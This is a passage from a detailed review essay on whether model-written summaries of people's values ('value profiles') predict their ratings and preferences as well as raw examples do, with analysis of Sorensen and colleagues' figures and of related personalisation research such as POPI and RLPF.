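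It is unclear why the Gemma profiles failed only on DICES. An encoder had far more text to process there, because each example was a whole conversation instead of a single question, and an average rater had about 200 of them. The smaller models may have handled that much text poorly. A shortage of training raters can't be the whole explanation, because the decoder learned to use Gemini's profiles from the same 80 people.

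### Profiles against demographics

Demographic information is the usual alternative to value profiles when a developer wants a model to represent different kinds of people. It barely helped predict individual ratings on two of the three large datasets that include it.

| Dataset | All demographics | Profile | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
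| DICES | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.070 |

(Usable information in nats, with profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro. ValuePrism has no demographics.)

The hate-speech dataset has 18 facts about each rater, including age, race, education, politics and whether the person has ever been a target of abuse. Together they gave the decoder 0.003 nats of predictive information, about a twentieth of what a profile gave. Ruth's age, sex and education would probably not have helped the decoder much in predicting how she would judge the bus joke.

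The exception is OpinionQA, where demographics beat profiles largely because some of the demographic questions, mainly those about politics, asked people about their values directly. Political ideology alone provided 0.091 nats of predictive information and party affiliation alone 0.069, whereas sex provided 0.002 and region none. Sorensen and colleagues also tested the "value" and "identity" columns separately. The value columns, which presumably cover politics and religion, provided 0.106 nats, and the identity columns provided 0.015.

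With both a profile and demographics, the decoder reached 0.158 nats on OpinionQA, as good as with 32 examples. If the two had contained entirely different information, the total could have been around 0.245, so they overlap heavily, as one would expect if the encoder mainly works out a person's politics from their answers on this dataset. For a developer who already knows a respondent's politics and other demographics, the profile adds 0.030 nats. On the other two datasets, adding demographics to a profile brought no improvement.

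Small differences between these numbers are not worth interpreting. On the hate-speech data, how important religion was to the rater gave 0.010 nats by itself, but all 18 facts together, including that one, gave only 0.003. The full set can't contain less information than one of its members, so either the decoder made poorer use of the longer list or the estimates are off by several thousandths of a nat.

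### Did the profile and the examples rest on the same ratings?

The headline ratio is meant to measure only the information lost when an encoder turns examples into a profile. This requires both decoders' inputs to come from the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues write that they do. But according to their notes on reproducing the experiment, the encoder received all the ratings in the first part of the rater's split, while the decoder with examples received only the first 16 or 32 of them. The two descriptions match only for raters whose first part had no more ratings than that limit.

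The dataset sizes allow a rough estimate of how often the cap mattered, assuming each person supplied the average number of ratings for their dataset.

| Dataset | Ratings per rater | Cap on examples | Raters for whom the encoder read more than the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | about 73 | 32 | just over half |
| Hate speech | about 43 | 32 | about a quarter |
| DICES | about 400 | 16 | about 96% |
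| ValuePrism | about 44 | 32 | about a quarter |

So the DICES comparison is between a profile written from about 200 ratings, on average, and 16 raw ratings. The raw ratings were presumably capped because whole conversations make prompts long. Because the two inputs differ so much in size, the resulting 71% does not measure how much predictive information summarising loses.

The cap matters because extra examples were still improving predictions when it was reached. On DICES, going from 8 to 16 examples added 0.016 nats, and on the other three datasets going from 16 to 32 added between 0.010 and 0.023. If going from 16 to 32 examples on DICES had added half as much as the last doubling, or 0.008 nats, the examples would have provided 0.113 nats instead of 0.105, and the profiles would have kept about 65% instead of 71%. The percentage might be lower still with all 200 or so ratings in the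 prompt, unless the decoder made poor use of such a long list.

Sorensen repeats the claim about the same examples in his dissertation, with the same four percentages. Sorensen and colleagues changed ">70%" in the preprint's abstract to "70%" in the conference version's, which is too slight a change to count as a correction.

The inequality affects the ratio but not the ranking. If the examples predicted better even though the encoder had an advantage, an equal comparison should favour them by more. The finding that raw examples beat profiles on all four datasets is therefore more reliable than the percentage usually reported with it. Of the three figures for human raters, the 76% for hate speech is probably the most reliable, because the cap affected fewer people there.

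### The 220% on PRISM

On PRISM, the dataset of choices between chatbot replies, the profiles seem to have kept 220% of the examples' predictive information. Taken at face value, this would be the study's best evidence that a summary can predict better than the ratings it was made from.

The percentage is the reduction in the decoder's loss from profiles divided by the reduction from examples, and both reductions are very small. The loss was 0.684 without rater information, 0.676 with examples and 0.665 with profiles. Examples therefore reduced it by about 0.009 nats and profiles by about 0.020, while each loss has an uncertainty of between 0.004 and 0.008. The percentage would have been about 140% if the loss with examples had been 0.670, the lower end of its interval, and close to 1,000% if it had been 0.682, the upper end.

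Other results on PRISM are just as erratic. The decoder did worse with two examples than with one. Adding whether the rater had indirectly used language models raised the average loss to 0.833 ± 0.145, so at least one of the five training runs must have gone badly wrong. Assigning equal probability to two replies gives a loss of 0.693, so none of these decoders had learned much about anybody's preferences.

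The PRISM results are weak evidence in favour of the profiles. All three encoders came out above 100%, at 145%, 191% and 220%, but these percentages share the same unreliable denominator, so they aren't three separate confirmations. PRISM raters made fewer than six choices each on average, so the encoder seldom had more than three or four to read and the cap on examples hardly mattered. These data can't settle whether profiles do relatively well when examples are that scarce, but it would be worth testing properly.

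Sorensen and colleagues' claim that profiles keep more than 70% leaves out both small datasets. This excludes the 220% result, but also the 52% that Gemini's profiles kept on Habermas-Likert, the British survey. The 52% estimate is noisy too, though less so. Raters in that survey gave about 12 answers each, so the encoder and the decoder with examples received nearly the same ratings.

### Most of the uncertainty remains

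The examples didn't contain a great deal of predictive information, so a profile that keeps three-quarters of it doesn't necessarily predict a person's judgements well. For human raters, even the largest number of examples removed only 14% to 16% of the loss that the decoder had without any rater information, and profiles removed 11% or 12%. On ValuePrism the corresponding reductions were larger, at 36% and 34%.

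On the hate-speech data, the decoder gave the rater's real answer a typical probability of 57% with no information about the rater, 60% with a profile and 61% with examples. On DICES the figures were 51%, 55% and 57%. A profile therefore improves the predictions, but the decoder still often gives the rater's answer a low probability.

Part of the reason is that raters' answers depend a good deal on the item. On OpinionQA, a guesser who knew only how often each answer occurs in the whole dataset would have a loss of 1.290 nats. Knowing the question lowers this by 0.303, and knowing the rater's answers to other questions lowers it by only another 0.158. On DICES, the rater matters more. Knowing the conversation lowers the loss by 0.074 nats, and the rater's examples lower it by 0.105.

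It is still unclear what accounts for the rest. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty a profile removes is uncertainty about the rater's values. They call what is left "aleatoric", meaning random variation that no knowledge of the rater's values would reduce. I think this label is too strong, because a better profile or a few more facts about the rater can remove some of what is left, and that part was therefore not random. On OpinionQA, the remaining loss was 0.918 with profiles by Gemma 2 9B and 0.870 with profiles by Gemini, for the same raters and answers. Adding demographics lowered it to 0.829.

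The remainder must come partly from values that the encoder missed or the decoder misread, and partly from things that aren't values, such as how a rater understood the instructions. Some of it also comes from people's inconsistency, since no description of Ruth could predict an answer that she would change if asked again the next day. Asking raters the same questions twice would show how large this last part is, and so how much a perfect profile could capture.

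## Why might a summary help a model more than the examples themselves?

It is natural to think that it can't, because the encoder works out Ruth's profile from her ratings, and summarising can only lose some of what they reveal. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this exact. If *E* is a rater's examples, *t*(*E*) is any text computed from them, and *Y* is the rater's answer to a new item, then

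*I*(*t*(*E*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*E*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An encoder adds knowledge of its own, such as which attitudes tend to go together, but the theorem still holds because mutual information assumes a perfect predictor, which would already include this knowledge.

### Processing can make information usable

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, accept the theorem but argue that it sets the wrong standard for machine learning. For example, anybody with unlimited computing power could decrypt an encrypted message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with whatever the reader wants to predict. But a real reader, whose computing power is limited, learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting it greatly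 increases the information that reader can use, even though it adds none in the theorem's sense. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about very simple predictors, noting that one limited to linear relationships may get little from data that encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear way.

A profile could in principle keep more than 100% of the examples' usable information, but only if the encoder does something that the decoder can't do or doesn't learn to do in training. If the decoder could turn the examples into the same summary and then predict from it, the summary would bring no advantage.

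A word puzzle shows how large the effect could be. A hidden rule divides ten words into two groups:

- Yes: almost, begins, biopsy, chintz, forty
- No: cotton, doctor, mostly, starts, thirty

The words in the first group all have their letters in alphabetical order. Most people who saw only the examples would look for a connection in meaning and find none, but anyone who has been told the rule can see at once that "ghost" belongs in the group.

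Suppose that half of all new words follow the rule. A reader with no clue assigns each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. After seeing the ten examples, the reader might have a vague hunch and assign the right answer 60%, for a loss of 0.51. Once told the rule, the reader assigns the right answer 95%, for a loss of 0.05. The usable information is the reduction in loss, which is 0.18 nats for the examples and 0.64 for the rule, so the summary "preserves" about 350% of the usable information in the examples.

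### Finding a rule is harder than applying it

Language models seem to have more trouble finding rules than applying them. In one experiment in *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two sets of tasks with exact rules, such as a function that changes one list of numbers into another. On both sets, the models were worse at stating the rule behind a group of examples than at applying the correct rule when given it.

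This gap is the best argument for using a strong encoder. The encoder needs to find the pattern in a person's ratings only once, and a cheaper decoder can then apply it to every new item. Sorensen and colleagues' results partly fit this argument. Stronger encoders mostly wrote more useful profiles for the same decoder, but even the best profiles helped it less than the examples did.

The main experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests a reason. They compared answering directly with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average. On the two datasets where the number of examples could vary, this gap widened as the number rose from 3 to 15.

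On one of the datasets, models inferred and applied the right rule in 5% of cases, but their final answers after reasoning were correct in 17%. They were evidently using patterns in the examples that they couldn't put into words. A decoder given the raw examples can use such patterns, but a profile contains only what the encoder could express.

The comparison with profiles is loose. Part of the drop in accuracy came from putting any text between the examples and the answer, since reciting Shakespeare's sonnets there also tended to lower it. A decoder given a profile doesn't have this problem. The tasks also had exact rules, which people's values seldom follow. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at stating what they have learned from examples.

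### Many examples in a short prompt

A summary can also save space. The evidence for this is stronger, though it comes from reasoning problems rather than values. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, had GPT-4.1 read 100 or 150 worked examples of a task and write down what was needed to solve it. This "cheat sheet" replaced the examples in the prompt, apart from two that showed the answer format. The table gives averages over eight tasks, with length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

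| Prompt | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 examples chosen for similarity to each test item (best of three methods) | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet | 90.0% | 2,036 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |

The cheat sheet scored within a point of the full set of examples at about a twentieth of the length, and about three points higher than eight examples. So a summary may be the best thing to put in a short prompt, even when the full set of examples would work better.

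On the DICES dataset, a value profile helped the decoder about as much as five rated conversations. The profile is almost certainly shorter than five conversations, so it gives about the same help in less space.

The conditions favoured the cheat sheet. The problems had correct answers, and the examples came with written explanations of those answers, whereas an encoder usually sees only a person's verdicts. Honda and colleagues also chose tasks on which many examples had outperformed a few by more than a percentage point, so the additional examples contained something useful for a summary to capture.

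The cheat sheet did poorly on one task, in which the model had to decide whom a pronoun refers to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence doesn't settle it. The sheet included advice to use common sense, so the model often named somebody when it should have answered "ambiguous". Honda and colleagues replaced that advice with an instruction not to rely on world knowledge, which raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. They suspect that models have difficulty inferring rules that go against common sense.

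If they are right, profiles may be least reliable for people with unusual views. An encoder that drifts towards the ordinary view could describe Owen well enough if most people judge as he does, but it would miss what is distinctive about someone who judges differently. Profiles are most useful for such people, because a decoder can predict an average person's judgements fairly well without one.

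### Items unlike the examples

A general statement might also help with an item that resembles none of the examples. "Objects to remarks that belittle a person or a group" applies as directly to a joke about someone's haircut as to the one about the bus drivers. Given only Ruth's ratings, the decoder must first infer what the haircut joke has in common with a remark about a failed exam.

There is little direct evidence for this. In the cheat-sheet experiment, one fixed text did at least as well as examples chosen for their similarity to each test item, so the model didn't need to see similar cases, but all the test items for a sheet came from the task it described. Sorensen and colleagues likewise drew a rater's examples and held-out items at random from the same pool. Sorting the held-out items by their similarity to the nearest example could show whether profiles catch up with the examples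 on the least similar items, but they don't report this comparison.

### The choice and order of examples

A few-shot prompt also reflects arbitrary choices unrelated to the rater, such as which ratings it includes and in what order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how these choices affect accuracy. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, arranged each set in ten orders, and tested the resulting hundred prompts on the same 500 items. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.3 percentage points when they changed the examples and 2.0 points when they changed only the order. For Gemma 2 9B, which Sorensen and colleagues used as their decoder, the figures were about 1.5 and 1.2.

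These effects are real but modest. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) still describes order as a much larger problem that can shift accuracy by tens of percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute a finding of that size to early experiments with GPT-3, and their own models all varied much less. They could also find a good order by testing several on a separate set of labelled items, but the order that worked best on one set of maths problems was only about average on another.

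Adding examples doesn't reliably help a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task. In *Delta-KNN* (2025), which used few-shot prompting to detect Alzheimer's disease, performance peaked at four examples and then fluctuated. With most ways of choosing examples, a single example was much worse than none, probably because it biased the model towards one answer. The fine-tuned decoders in the value profile experiments mostly kept improving up to 16 or 32 examples, so fine-tuning seems to remove much of this problem.

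The decoder sees only the profile, so the order of the examples can't affect it directly. But the encoder still reads the examples in some order, and a bad order could spoil the profile and so affect every prediction about that person. Honda and colleagues found that writing a cheat sheet mostly added no more variation than prompts with examples already had. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that summarising makes predictions steadier.

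The order of the examples is also unlikely to explain much of the average difference between profiles and examples. Li and colleagues used one prompt for a whole test set, so a bad order lowered the entire score. Raters each have their own prompt, so the effects of good and bad orders should largely cancel out across hundreds of people, though an individual like Ruth could still get a bad order.

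### When the words are right

The most informative test uses ValuePrism, a dataset in which each "rater" is a single value, right or duty, so Sorensen and colleagues could give the decoder the true value as text.

| What the decoder receives | Usable information (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rater information | 0 | 59.2% |
| Profile by Gemini | 0.286 | 77.3% |
| Up to 32 examples | 0.305 | 77.9% |
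| True value | 0.358 | 80.1% |
| True value and Gemini's profile | 0.361 | 80.3% |

A few words stating the true value beat 32 examples by a margin well beyond the measurement uncertainty. Adding Gemini's profile to the true value brought almost no further improvement, so the profile contained little extra useful information. On this dataset, then, the decoder could use words, and profiles did worse than examples because they didn't contain the right ones.

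The result doesn't show that a summary of the examples can beat the examples themselves. The true value didn't come from the examples, so it added information about the rater that might have helped even a perfect predictor. The two verdicts about homelessness described earlier fit both compassion and the right to housing, and only the true value shows which one the rater holds. An encoder could match the true value's 0.358 nats only if the examples contained enough evidence to identify that value.

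The way the labels were made also favours a summary in words. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to each of 31,000 situations written by people. GPT-4 also decided whether each value, right or duty supported the action, opposed it, or could go either way. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. Three human annotators checked each case in a tenth of the dataset, and all three accepted GPT-4's verdict 87% of the time.

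The verdicts are therefore mostly reasonable, but they came from a language model that was given the name of the value, not from people who hold it. The decoder later received the same name as the "true value". The stated value is also relevant to nearly every item, because GPT-4 listed only values that it classed as relevant. Ruth is harder to describe because her tolerance of swearing is irrelevant to most of what she rates, and where it is relevant, another of her values may outweigh it.

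The right summary can help a model more than examples when one short text accounts for nearly all of a rater's answers. Human raters don't come with such a text, and it is unknown whether a few lines could account for their answers as fully.

### What a summary leaves out

Raw examples had a clear advantage in the one experiment where the decoder predicted what people wrote instead of which option they chose. In the British opinion survey, Habermas-Likert, respondents had justified each rating in a few sentences. Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to predict these justifications and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the decoder assigns the real text a higher probability. Examples of a respondent's earlier answers lowered the perplexity, but profiles and demographics made no significant difference.

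One likely reason is style. Some respondents began every justification with the same phrase, and some wrote much more than others. A few examples are enough to show these habits, but an encoder asked to describe values and beliefs is unlikely to record them. Perplexity is calculated over every word, so a decoder scores better by predicting a familiar opening, even if it is wrong about the opinion that follows.

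The dataset, with only 259 respondents, may also have been too small. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a better-trained decoder might have benefited from the profiles. Repeating the experiment with an encoder that also describes each person's style could help separate the two explanations.

If style is the main reason, the loss matters a great deal when a model has to write as Ruth would, but hardly at all when it only has to predict whether she would call a joke toxic. Ratings may also reflect personal habits. One person might avoid the ends of a seven-point scale while another uses little else, and a decoder couldn't infer which from a list of values.

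### Training a model to use raw examples

Another approach is to keep the examples and train the model to use them better. Taylor Sorensen took this approach about seven months after releasing the value profile paper, in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025). The resulting system won both tasks of the Learning With Disagreements competition. One task was to predict individual raters' labels, and the other was to predict the distribution of all raters' labels for an item. The system predicted each rater's label, then combined those predictions to estimate the distribution.

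The system has three parts:

- **General training.** Sorensen and Choi trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on more than 40 datasets that involve human variation or other kinds of uncertainty. They shuffled the examples, and trained the model only to predict the answers.
- **Training on the competition data.** They then trained the model on long sequences of ratings, each from a single rater. Every rater is like a small new task, so the model gets practice in adapting to a person from examples.
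- **Examples in the prompt.** To predict a new rating, the model receives the rater's demographics and as many randomly chosen past ratings as fit into 3,000 tokens, usually between 16 and 35.

The competition had two large datasets, in which hundreds of people judged irony or sarcasm, and two small ones, in which four people judged whether questions were paraphrases or whether one statement followed from another. The system predicted individuals best on both large datasets, but its lead was modest. On irony, it mispredicted 28.9% of individual labels, against 30.0% for the next team and 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. On the small datasets, another team predicted individuals better.

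Sorensen and Choi also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for predicting individuals. The irony and entailment columns show the error rate, and the other two show how far the prediction was from the rater's real score, so lower is better in all four.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
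| Only one example in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the competition data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No general training | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Larger model (27B), no training of either kind | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Reducing the prompt to one example made the predictions worse on all four datasets. On the paraphrase data, they got worse even though the prompt identified the rater and the model had trained on that rater's other answers. On the two large datasets, training on the competition data helped about as much as having many examples, and the trained model predicted better than an untrained one more than twice its size. On the small datasets, the differences between the training conditions were not significant.

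The runner-up in both tasks, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also used raw ratings. It prompted a language model with a rater's past labels, and its developers focused on how to choose them.

Training a decoder to adapt to examples leaves an encoder less information to make usable, so a summary that helps an untrained model may not help a trained one. The competition shows that raw examples work well, but neither system was compared with value profiles, so we don't know whether examples would have beaten profiles on these datasets. The direct comparison is still the one by Sorensen and colleagues, in which the decoders for examples were also trained and also won.

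Raw examples take up a lot of space in a prompt. With Opt-ICL, the model has to read a long prompt for every prediction, and the irony test set alone took 23 and a half hours on one processor, though Sorensen and Choi note that they hadn't optimised this. Each rater in the irony dataset had supplied about 120 training ratings, but only about 16 fitted into the prompt, so the system left out the rest.

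A profile of the other 100 or so examples could be added to the prompt in a few lines. Sorensen and Choi did not try this, and none of the conditions in the original value profile experiments gave the decoder both a profile and examples. The combination would be worth testing because the profile would only need to contain something useful that the examples in the prompt leave out, even if it were no better than the examples overall.

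## Can a model be trained to write better profiles?

Training improves the summaries that a model writes about a person. In several experiments, trained summaries led to better predictions of users' choices than the raw examples did, but the largest gains came with simulated users. In the one direct comparison that used real people's choices between chatbot replies, the advantage over raw examples was about three percentage points.

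### Rewarding a summary for its usefulness

Nobody has the correct profile of Ruth, so an encoder can't learn by imitating it. *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) instead scored each summary by how well another model could use it to predict a person's choices. A small Google model, Gemini Nano-2, read a list of 50 films, books or places that somebody had rated, and wrote a summary. A larger frozen model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, read only the summary and tried to pick the person's next item from four options. The summary got a point if the pick was right, plus a bonus for brevity. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the small model's weights to make it more likely to write summaries like those that scored well.

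On average, the trained summaries improved predictions by 13.4% over untrained ones. They also improved predictions by 12.4% over the full history, though they were only about a quarter as long. That advantage applies to a predictor that wasn't trained on the task. A version of Gemini 1.0 Pro fine-tuned to predict the next item reached 94% accuracy, but it failed completely at every other task.

With ratings like Ruth's, the reward can be more precise than right or wrong. It can be the decoder's prediction loss with its sign reversed. For an encoder *π*, a person's examples *e*, a profile *v* that the encoder writes from them, and a further item *x* with the real answer *y*, the goal is to maximise

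E[ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *v*)] − *α* KL(*π*(· | *e*) ‖ *π*₀(· | *e*))

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the untrained encoder *π*₀. KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A higher reward means a lower loss, so this training directly increases the usable information in the profile for that particular decoder.

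### One training step

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from predicting choices to writing replies. Its encoder summarises what is known about a user, usually a few pairs of replies with the preferred one marked. A second model, the generator, uses this summary to write a personalised reply to a new request.

The reward comes from direct preference optimisation, a method of training a model on pairs of better and worse replies. For a request *x*, a preferred reply *y*₁, a rejected reply *y*₂ and a summary *z*, the loss is

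*ℓ* = −ln σ( *β* [ ln (*G*(*y*₁ | *x*, *z*) / *G*₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − ln (*G*(*y*₂ | *x*, *z*) / *G*₀(*y*₂ | *x*)) ] )

*G* is the generator, *G*₀ is the original generator without a summary, *β* is a scaling constant, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) turns any number into a probability. The expression in square brackets is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred reply minus the increase for the rejected one.

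Suppose a user asks what went wrong in his job interview. Ruth prefers a reply that lists his mistakes bluntly to one that lists the same mistakes and adds a jibe. The encoder has read some of her other choices and tries out several summaries, and the frozen generator computes how each one changes the log-probabilities of the two replies. (The numbers are invented, with *β* = 0.1.)

| Summary | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Difference | Loss |
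|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants blunt criticism without ridicule | +6 | +1 | +5 | 0.47 |
| Wants clear, helpful replies | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Enjoys teasing | +2 | +5 | −3 | 0.85 |

The second summary makes both replies more likely, so it does no better than no summary. The training algorithm compares each summary's reward with the group's average, then makes the first summary more likely and the third less likely. In a real training step, POPI's encoder writes eight summaries for each of eight users, and it trains for 2,500 steps on most benchmarks. An optional second stage keeps the encoder fixed and uses the same loss to train the generator to use its summaries.

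Chen and colleagues show that the average loss equals the uncertainty about the choice without any user information, minus the information the summary contains about that choice, plus the generator's error in using the summary. A summary can't contain more of this information than the examples it is based on, so if trained summaries achieve a lower loss than raw examples, the generator's error must be smaller with the summaries.

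### Trained summaries against raw examples

Three of POPI's four benchmarks have synthetic users, each with a written persona that the encoder and generator never receive. In ELIX, users want scientific explanations at one of five educational levels. In Review, they want reviews with a certain sentiment or length. In Roleplay, they have detailed personas, such as a Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability. The encoder received four preference pairs per user, or eight in Roleplay. Both the encoder and the generator started as Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model.

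The table gives two scores. Accuracy is how often the user information shifted the generator's probabilities towards the reply that the user preferred. Win rate is how often GPT-4o, given the persona, judged the personalised reply better than an unpersonalised one. For both scores, 50% means that the user information didn't help.

| What the generator received | ELIX: accuracy, win rate | Review: accuracy, win rate | Roleplay: accuracy, win rate |
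|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen generator** | | | |
| Raw examples | 56%, 49% | 51%, 53% | 53%, 35% |
| Untrained summary | 56%, 47% | 52%, 58% | 53%, 39% |
| Trained summary | 71%, 64% | 92%, 81% | 55%, 55% |
| **Fine-tuned generator** | | | |
| Raw examples | 74%, 56% | 95%, 90% | 65%, 39% |
| Untrained summary | 62%, 40% | 78%, 65% | 66%, 53% |
| Trained summary | 80%, 64% | 96%, 88% | 72%, 70% |

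The raw examples took about 3,000 tokens and an untrained summary about 530. Trained summaries averaged 53 tokens on ELIX, 321 on Review and 200 on Roleplay, even though the reward had no term for length. Untrained summaries of about 79 tokens did no better on ELIX than the longer untrained ones, so brevity doesn't explain the gains.

The lower half of the table is a harder test, because there the generator could also learn to use raw examples. On ELIX and Roleplay, trained summaries still gave accuracy six or seven points higher than raw examples did, well beyond the sampling error. This is the best evidence so far that a summary can be more useful than the examples behind it, although Sorensen and colleagues found the opposite with an encoder that they prompted but didn't train.

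There are two reasons for caution. First, ELIX has only five kinds of user, so an encoder trained on 20,000 users mainly needs to recognise which kind each one is. As with ValuePrism, a few words can describe each user almost perfectly. Second, the generator was small and may have made poor use of a 3,000-token prompt.

On the fourth benchmark, AlignX, raw user information worked better than profiles once the generator had been fine-tuned, by 2 to 3.5 points on all four test sets. The dataset comes from forum discussions, and its user information includes demographics and past posts as well as preference pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the encoder, which was trained with a frozen generator, learned to leave out details that only a fine-tuned generator could have used.

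### Generators that took no part in the training

Any language model can read a summary in plain English. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight other models, all frozen, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On ELIX, the average win rate was 71% with summaries from the trained summarizer, 63% with raw examples and 56% with summaries from an untrained one. On Review, the figures were 80%, 63% and 54%, and on Roleplay they were 53%, 43% and 48%. Training mattered more than size. On ELIX, summaries by an untrained Llama model with 90 billion weights reached only 64%.

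Part of the trained summaries' lead over raw examples on ELIX comes from the smallest model, a Llama with 1 billion weights, which scored 27% with raw examples and 63% with trained summaries. Without it, the average lead falls from about 8 points to 4. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with raw examples on ELIX, though 200 comparisons per model are too few to make either difference reliable. Newer models may need less help using raw examples, but on Review all eight models did better with trained summaries.

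### Training both models together

In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) alternated between updating the encoder and training the decoder on the updated encoder's summaries. Their decoder is a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The probability that a user with summary *z* prefers reply A to reply B is σ(*r*(A | *z*) − *r*(B | *z*)), and the encoder's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the user's real choice.

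The table shows the decoder's accuracy on new choices. The encoder had 3 billion weights and the decoder half a billion.

| What distinguishes the users | Raw examples | Untrained summary | Trained summary | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Birds or rabbits, after training on cats and dogs | 72.5% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Helpfulness or honesty | 59.6% | 59.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
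| A mix of four qualities | 57.2% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| Real users (PRISM) | 60.1% | – | 62.9% | – |

The second row suggests that summaries help with items unlike those the decoder was trained on. After training only on cats and dogs, the decoder did much better with bird and rabbit lovers when it had a summary. The uncertainty is about ten points either way for both kinds of summary, so the trained summary's lead over the examples is reliable, but its lead over the untrained summary could be due to chance.

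For users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, the trained summary worked as well as the true preference. The real users of PRISM, who each had six conversations on topics they chose, were much harder to predict. A decoder with no user information reached 59.8% accuracy. Raw examples added almost nothing to that, and trained summaries added three points. These results are for people whose earlier conversations were in the training data, and every personalised method did poorly on new people.

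Nam and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's replies to new PRISM users won 72% of comparisons when it had a summary from the trained model. These comparisons were against GPT-4o without any user information, so they don't show whether summaries work better than examples. Another reward model, rather than the users, judged the replies, given the users' survey answers about what they wanted from a chatbot.

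### Checking the summary instead of training the encoder

The encoder in Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, keeps its original weights. The method tests the encoder's explanations on the user's own choices, in three steps:

- A model guesses which of two replies the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some further pairs.
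- From these explanations, the model writes a persona, which is a short description of the user.
- With the persona in the prompt, the method searches for the most informative examples in the same way.

The final prompt contains the persona and the chosen examples. Ryan and colleagues tested each part separately on 131 real users from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and about 720 from PRISM. The table shows how often two Llama models predicted the user's choice.

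| Prompt | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Both | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

(The uncertainty is about 4 points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM.)

With the larger model, the persona alone did no better than no user information, and adding it to the examples didn't improve results. The examples did help, and on PRISM they beat the persona by well more than the uncertainty. But the method had already selected these examples and added the model's explanations to them.

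The smaller model benefited more from personas, especially when it wrote them using instructions that the larger model had helped refine. With those instructions, it reached 59.2% on Arena with a persona alone and 61.6% with a persona and examples. Ryan and colleagues write that the best version included examples in all six of their settings, but their results contain one exception. On PRISM, a 3-billion-weight model scored a tenth of a point higher with the persona alone.

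A reward model that had no information about individual users predicted their choices better than any of these prompts did. After training on thousands of other people's choices, the 70B version predicted 71.5% of choices correctly on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas changed these figures by less than the uncertainty. On these datasets, learning what people generally like helped prediction more than a description of the particular person did.

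### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Whether users are simulated or real matters because simulated users could favour one method over another. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) ran nearly the same experiment with both. Participants edited short summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit an audience, such as children watching television. The system then tried to match their style in the next summary, using either their last five edits as examples or a running list of preferences inferred from the edits.

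When GPT-4o simulated the participants, both methods beat an unpersonalised system after a single edit and then stopped improving. The two methods performed about equally well for three of the four audiences. With human participants, only the preference list improved between the first summary and the last.

This result is weak evidence in favour of written preferences. Only 30 of the 76 recruits remained after dropouts and exclusions, and just eight of them were in the preference-list group, which had lost the most people. All eight seem to have cut sentences and reworded little, so they may have been tired or bored.

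The differences between people and GPT-4o are better established. GPT-4o's edited texts for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o also tended to rewrite texts that were already suitable unless it first had to decide whether they needed editing.

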